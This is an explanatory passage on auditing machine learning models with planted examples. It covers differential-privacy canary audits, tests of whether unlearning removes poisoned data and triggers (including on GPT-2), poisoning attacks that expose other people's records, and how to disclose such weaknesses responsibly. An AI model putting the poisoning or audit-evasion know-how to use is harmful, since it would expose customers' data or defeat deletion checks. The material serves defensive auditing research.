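Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoned examples as canaries. After a first round of training to choose the cutoff, they trained 500 models on each version of the data. On shopping records, with a proved ε of 4, their canaries gave a lower bound of 0.46, while an ordinary membership inference attack gave 0.04. In some tests they planted up to eight copies of a canary to make it easier to detect, but they then had to divide the bound by the number of copies. The number of runs also limits the bound. With 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, it can't exceed 4.54, even for a model with no privacy protection.

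They also found that the starting weights matter. In one set of tests on clothing pictures with a proved ε of 4, the bound was 0.89 when every run started from the same weights and 0.08 when each run started from the usual random weights. The proof covers any starting weights, so it can't reflect this difference. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) uses this effect by choosing starting weights that expose the canary as much as possible.

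Training hundreds of models takes too much compute when the networks are large. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, instead audit a single model with many canaries. They toss a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training set, train once, and score each canary by how strongly the model seems to have memorised it. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones left out, and makes no guess about the rest. Steinke and colleagues prove that, if δ is negligible, the number of correct guesses can't reliably exceed what would be expected if each guess had a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of being right. That probability is 73% for an ε of 1 and 98% for an ε of 4.

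Suppose the bank's auditor makes 200 guesses and gets 170 right. That 85% success rate corresponds to an ε of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7, and allowing for chance at 95% confidence lowers the bound to about 1.4.

The table compares the proved and measured values in several audits.

| Audit | What the auditor controls | Data | Proved ε | Lower bound found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Some training examples | Shopping records | 4 | 0.46 |
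| Steinke and colleagues | Some of the pushes during training | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Steinke and colleagues | Some of the pushes during training | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | The starting weights | MNIST | 10 | 6.48 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | The starting weights | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4.96 |

The figures from Steinke and colleagues assume an unusually powerful auditor who can insert artificial gradients and see the weights after every training step. When the auditor could insert only images and see only the final model, the bounds were much weaker, especially if the training set also contained many other images. Steinke and colleagues also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so the true confidence is somewhat lower than the stated 95%. *UniAud* (2025) warns that one-run audits without access to the model's internals may understate the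 risk.

Even with a perfect attack, an audit's lower bound on ε can fall below the proved ε. In an idealised example with a proved ε of 4.38, the best bound Steinke and colleagues could obtain from one run was 2.7. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes another design that can give better estimates. The auditor divides the canaries into small sets, puts one from each set into the training data, and later tries to guess which one was included.

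Audits are most useful for catching implementation mistakes. Programmers can easily get DP-SGD wrong, for example by adding too little noise, and the model will still train normally. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports detecting privacy violations in flawed implementations, and *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) recommends that developers include audits in routine software tests.

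A low result is harder to interpret. According to Modi and colleagues, the best audits of DP-SGD now come within about 30% of the proved ε under a range of assumptions. But they built a version of DP-SGD that filters out unusual-looking examples during training, and standard audits of it measured an ε near zero, even though its proved ε is the same and its accuracy almost the same. The filter may improve privacy, or it may only remove the kind of canary that auditors plant and leave some other weakness undetected. Modi and colleagues designed canaries to get past their own filter and still measured less leakage than without it, but they say their measure does not guarantee protection against future attacks. An owner should therefore rely on the proved ε for protection and use the audit to look for errors.

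### Testing whether a model has forgotten

A customer may ask the bank to delete her records. The bank can remove them from the training file, but the classifier has already learned from them. Retraining the classifier without them would remove their influence. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation by adjusting the existing model.

Planted examples can test whether an unlearning method works. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poison some of the training data, train a model and measure the effect of the poison. They then use the unlearning method to try to remove every poisoned example, and measure the effect again. If the method works, the model should behave like one trained without those examples.

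One test of unlearning doesn't harm the model's accuracy. The auditor adds a faint random pattern to each chosen image and keeps a copy of the pattern. After training, the auditor calculates which small changes to the original image would raise the model's loss fastest, and compares them with the saved pattern. If the model never learned from the pattern, these changes should match it no better than they match fresh random noise. The test needs only one training run, while earlier tests of unlearning often required training hundreds of extra models for comparison.

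Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on the language model GPT-2, allowing each method up to 10% of the original computation. None consistently matched retraining, though most passed a standard membership inference test. A bank that used only that test could therefore wrongly tell the customer that her data's influence was gone.

Accuracy can also mislead when judging the simplest method, which continues training on the remaining data. Poisoning 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, but usually failed to remove the effects of the faint patterns or of attacks aimed at particular images. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that this is because poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, and in directions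 that training on clean data does little to reverse. They support this explanation with experiments on simpler linear models.

*MUBox* (2025) found that most of the unlearning methods it tested removed the effect of a planted trigger from a CIFAR-10 classifier, but several failed to remove the effect of flipped labels. A method that passes a test with one kind of planted example may therefore fail with another.

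In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) adapt the coin-toss audit to deletion. They divide some of the data into batches, train on a random half of the batches, unlearn that half, and try to guess from the finished model which batches were in it. Here ε measures how easily an observer could tell the unlearned model from one that never used the data. For two methods with mathematical guarantees, the lower bounds on ε were very small, which is consistent with the guarantees but doesn't prove them. For methods without guarantees, including continued training, the bounds often exceeded 50, which rules out a useful ε in those cases.

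The test can also be wrong. An auditor might compare the model's loss on the deleted records with its loss on records it has never seen, and expect no difference. But if the deleted loans date from a recession and the others don't, their losses would differ even after perfect deletion. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) therefore recommends first trying the test on a few models retrained without the records, where the right answer is known. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) similarly trains several models with the deleted period and several without it, each from a different random seed. It divides the difference between the two groups' average losses by the typical spread within a group. A result near zero means the test can't tell the two groups apart, so it couldn't detect a failed deletion.

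### When an outsider plants the examples

In a canary audit, the auditor measures what the model reveals about the canaries. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) found that planted data can also make a model reveal much more about other people's unaltered records. An attacker can do this by contributing a small part of the training data and later querying the model. The effect was largest for the records that had been best protected before.

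If the bank and its lending partners trained a classifier together, the partners could exploit this. Cryptographic methods let lenders train a shared model without seeing one another's files, but do not stop a dishonest lender from choosing its training data to expose the others' customers. An audit of a model trained only on honest contributions would not measure this risk.

Differential privacy still helps, because its guarantee applies to every possible dataset, including one with hostile additions. If the proved ε is 1 and the program is correct, each honest customer keeps that protection whatever the other lenders contribute. Informal measures that reduce memorisation don't guarantee this.

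### What a published result gives an attacker

Suppose the bank publishes a response curve for random label flips. An intruder who plans to relabel 36 carefully chosen loans can learn little from it, because the curve describes errors spread evenly through the file. If the bank also published how much the classifier's accuracy normally varies between retrainings, the intruder would learn how large a drop might go unnoticed. A list of the groups of borrowers for whom the classifier's decisions are easiest to change would help the intruder even more.

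How much this helps depends partly on whether results from one model apply to another. Suciu and colleagues tested a published attack that alters the inputs to a trained classifier, and found that it transferred less well from a substitute model to its target than researchers had believed. They point out that security companies often keep some features secret to make attacks harder. Private or scarce training data also hinders attackers, because they have to train the substitute on different examples. But an attacker may be able to find stand-ins for hidden features or influence them indirectly. For example, someone who posts messages to change which words are common also changes the number of messages, which could be a hidden feature.

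An attacker with a good substitute may not need the bank's results. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) shows that ordinary training on clean data is enough to predict which examples would be easy to attack. The bank can use the same predictions to decide which cases to protect first.

In their worst-case search, Zhu and colleagues similarly found that harmful error patterns identified on a substitute needing less compute than the full system also damaged slower systems that needed more. Using the substitute made the search more than ten times as fast on datasets with millions of rows. However, they had the real data, which most outsiders do not.

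These findings suggest that an attacker learns very little from a curve measured on public data but can learn a lot from details of a live system. The most sensitive part of a report may be an appendix that lists the classifier's features and settings, because those details help an attacker build a more accurate substitute model.

### Open or restricted publication

The main argument for publishing everything is that other people can check it. Readers could spot the duplicated rows in Paracha and colleagues' tables because the tables were public. Khan and Abusager did not publish the predictions needed to settle whether their forest lost accuracy. Publishing also helps other owners, who may use the same algorithm and have no testing team. Jagielski and colleagues compare privacy audits to cryptanalysis, in which researchers attack codes to help others design better ones. Modi and colleagues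 likewise hope that designers and auditors will keep improving in response to each other.

The argument for restriction is strongest when the weakness is specific to a system in use and its owner can't fix it quickly. A software company can often correct a faulty line of code in days, but the bank might need months to collect better data, retrain its classifier and have the new one approved. An attacker could use the published weakness throughout that time. Customers would bear some of the harm, although they had no say in the publication.

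The two sides disagree less once the report is divided into parts.

| Part of the report | Value to other researchers | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Method, code and results on public data | High: they can repeat the study | Low to moderate: the method still needs adapting |
| Overall response curve for a live system | Moderate: they can compare systems | Low |
| Features, settings and training records of a live system | High, but few have permission to use them | High: a closer substitute |
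| The cases or groups that are easiest to affect | Moderate: they can look for causes | High until the owner fixes the problem |

The first two parts can normally be public. The bank could show the other two to an independent reviewer to check that they support the published conclusions. This is weaker than public review because one reviewer may miss problems that many readers would notice.

Researchers who find a weakness in somebody else's system can use staged disclosure, a practice from software security. They tell the owner first, agree on a publication date, and publish the details after the owner has had time to respond. This is harder for a general weakness in a learning algorithm, which has no single owner. Publishing the weakness, along with a defence if one exists, then usually makes more sense than trying to warn every user privately.

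### Safeguards for planted examples

The earlier checks on authorisation, records, isolation and disposal also apply to canaries, but one-run audits make isolation difficult. They save money by testing the training run that produces the real model, so the live model is trained on the canaries. In the experiment by Steinke and colleagues, this lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%. Canaries with false labels could also affect decisions about similar customers. The bank should audit a separate copy if it can afford a second training run. Otherwise, whoever approves the audit should know that the canaries will be in the live model's training data, and the tester should compare the live model's decisions with those of an earlier model.

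Tests of unlearning also show why a complete log is essential. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that even full retraining fails to remove a trigger if unidentified poisoned examples remain in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again. The tester should therefore record each planted example before training begins, rather than try to find them all afterwards. Because unlearning is unreliable, the tester should also delete the altered model's file and every copy of it, rather than adjust the model and put it back into service.

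The log needs protection. If an outside auditor plants canaries to check whether a company deletes data on request, a company that can identify them can carefully remove their influence and neglect other people's deletion requests. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest provider can cheat some deletion tests based on planted triggers. An independent auditor should choose the canaries, make them resemble ordinary records as far as the test allows, and keep the list private until the audit is over. Canaries for the bank should describe invented borrowers, so that a leak exposes nobody.

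Audit results can leak information too. If the bank let anyone check whether a named person's records had been deleted, an outsider could find out who had been a customer. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) recognises this conflict and proposes giving auditors an internal signal that does not appear in the model's public outputs. The bank would then have to control and record who uses the signal.

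### Legal duties

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, so the bank's classifier would be high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

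The Act does not require any particular experiment or set a maximum loss of accuracy. A response curve can help show that a system tolerates bad data, but it can't establish compliance by itself. Random flips are weak evidence about poisoning, so the bank would also need targeted tests and controls on who can change its records. The Act also requires technical documentation that includes test logs and dated, signed test reports, so a well-kept record of a probe could be useful legally as well as scientifically.

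The Act originally set these duties to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a bank should check the timetable now in force. In the United States, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which Zhu and colleagues cite alongside Article 15, also calls for managing harmful bias and faults in data, but it is voluntary.

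Privacy law applies to the test. A copy of the loan file contains the same personal data as the original, so under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) the bank needs a lawful basis for using it and must keep it secure. The GDPR also gives people the right, with some exceptions, to have their data deleted. The law is less settled on how far that right extends to a model already trained on the data, which is one reason companies want unlearning methods they can verify.

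Many countries make it a crime to alter data in someone else's computer system without permission, and a useful research purpose may not be a defence. An outside researcher who wants to test how the bank's live classifier responds to false records should get the bank's written agreement first, or run the experiment on a public dataset instead.
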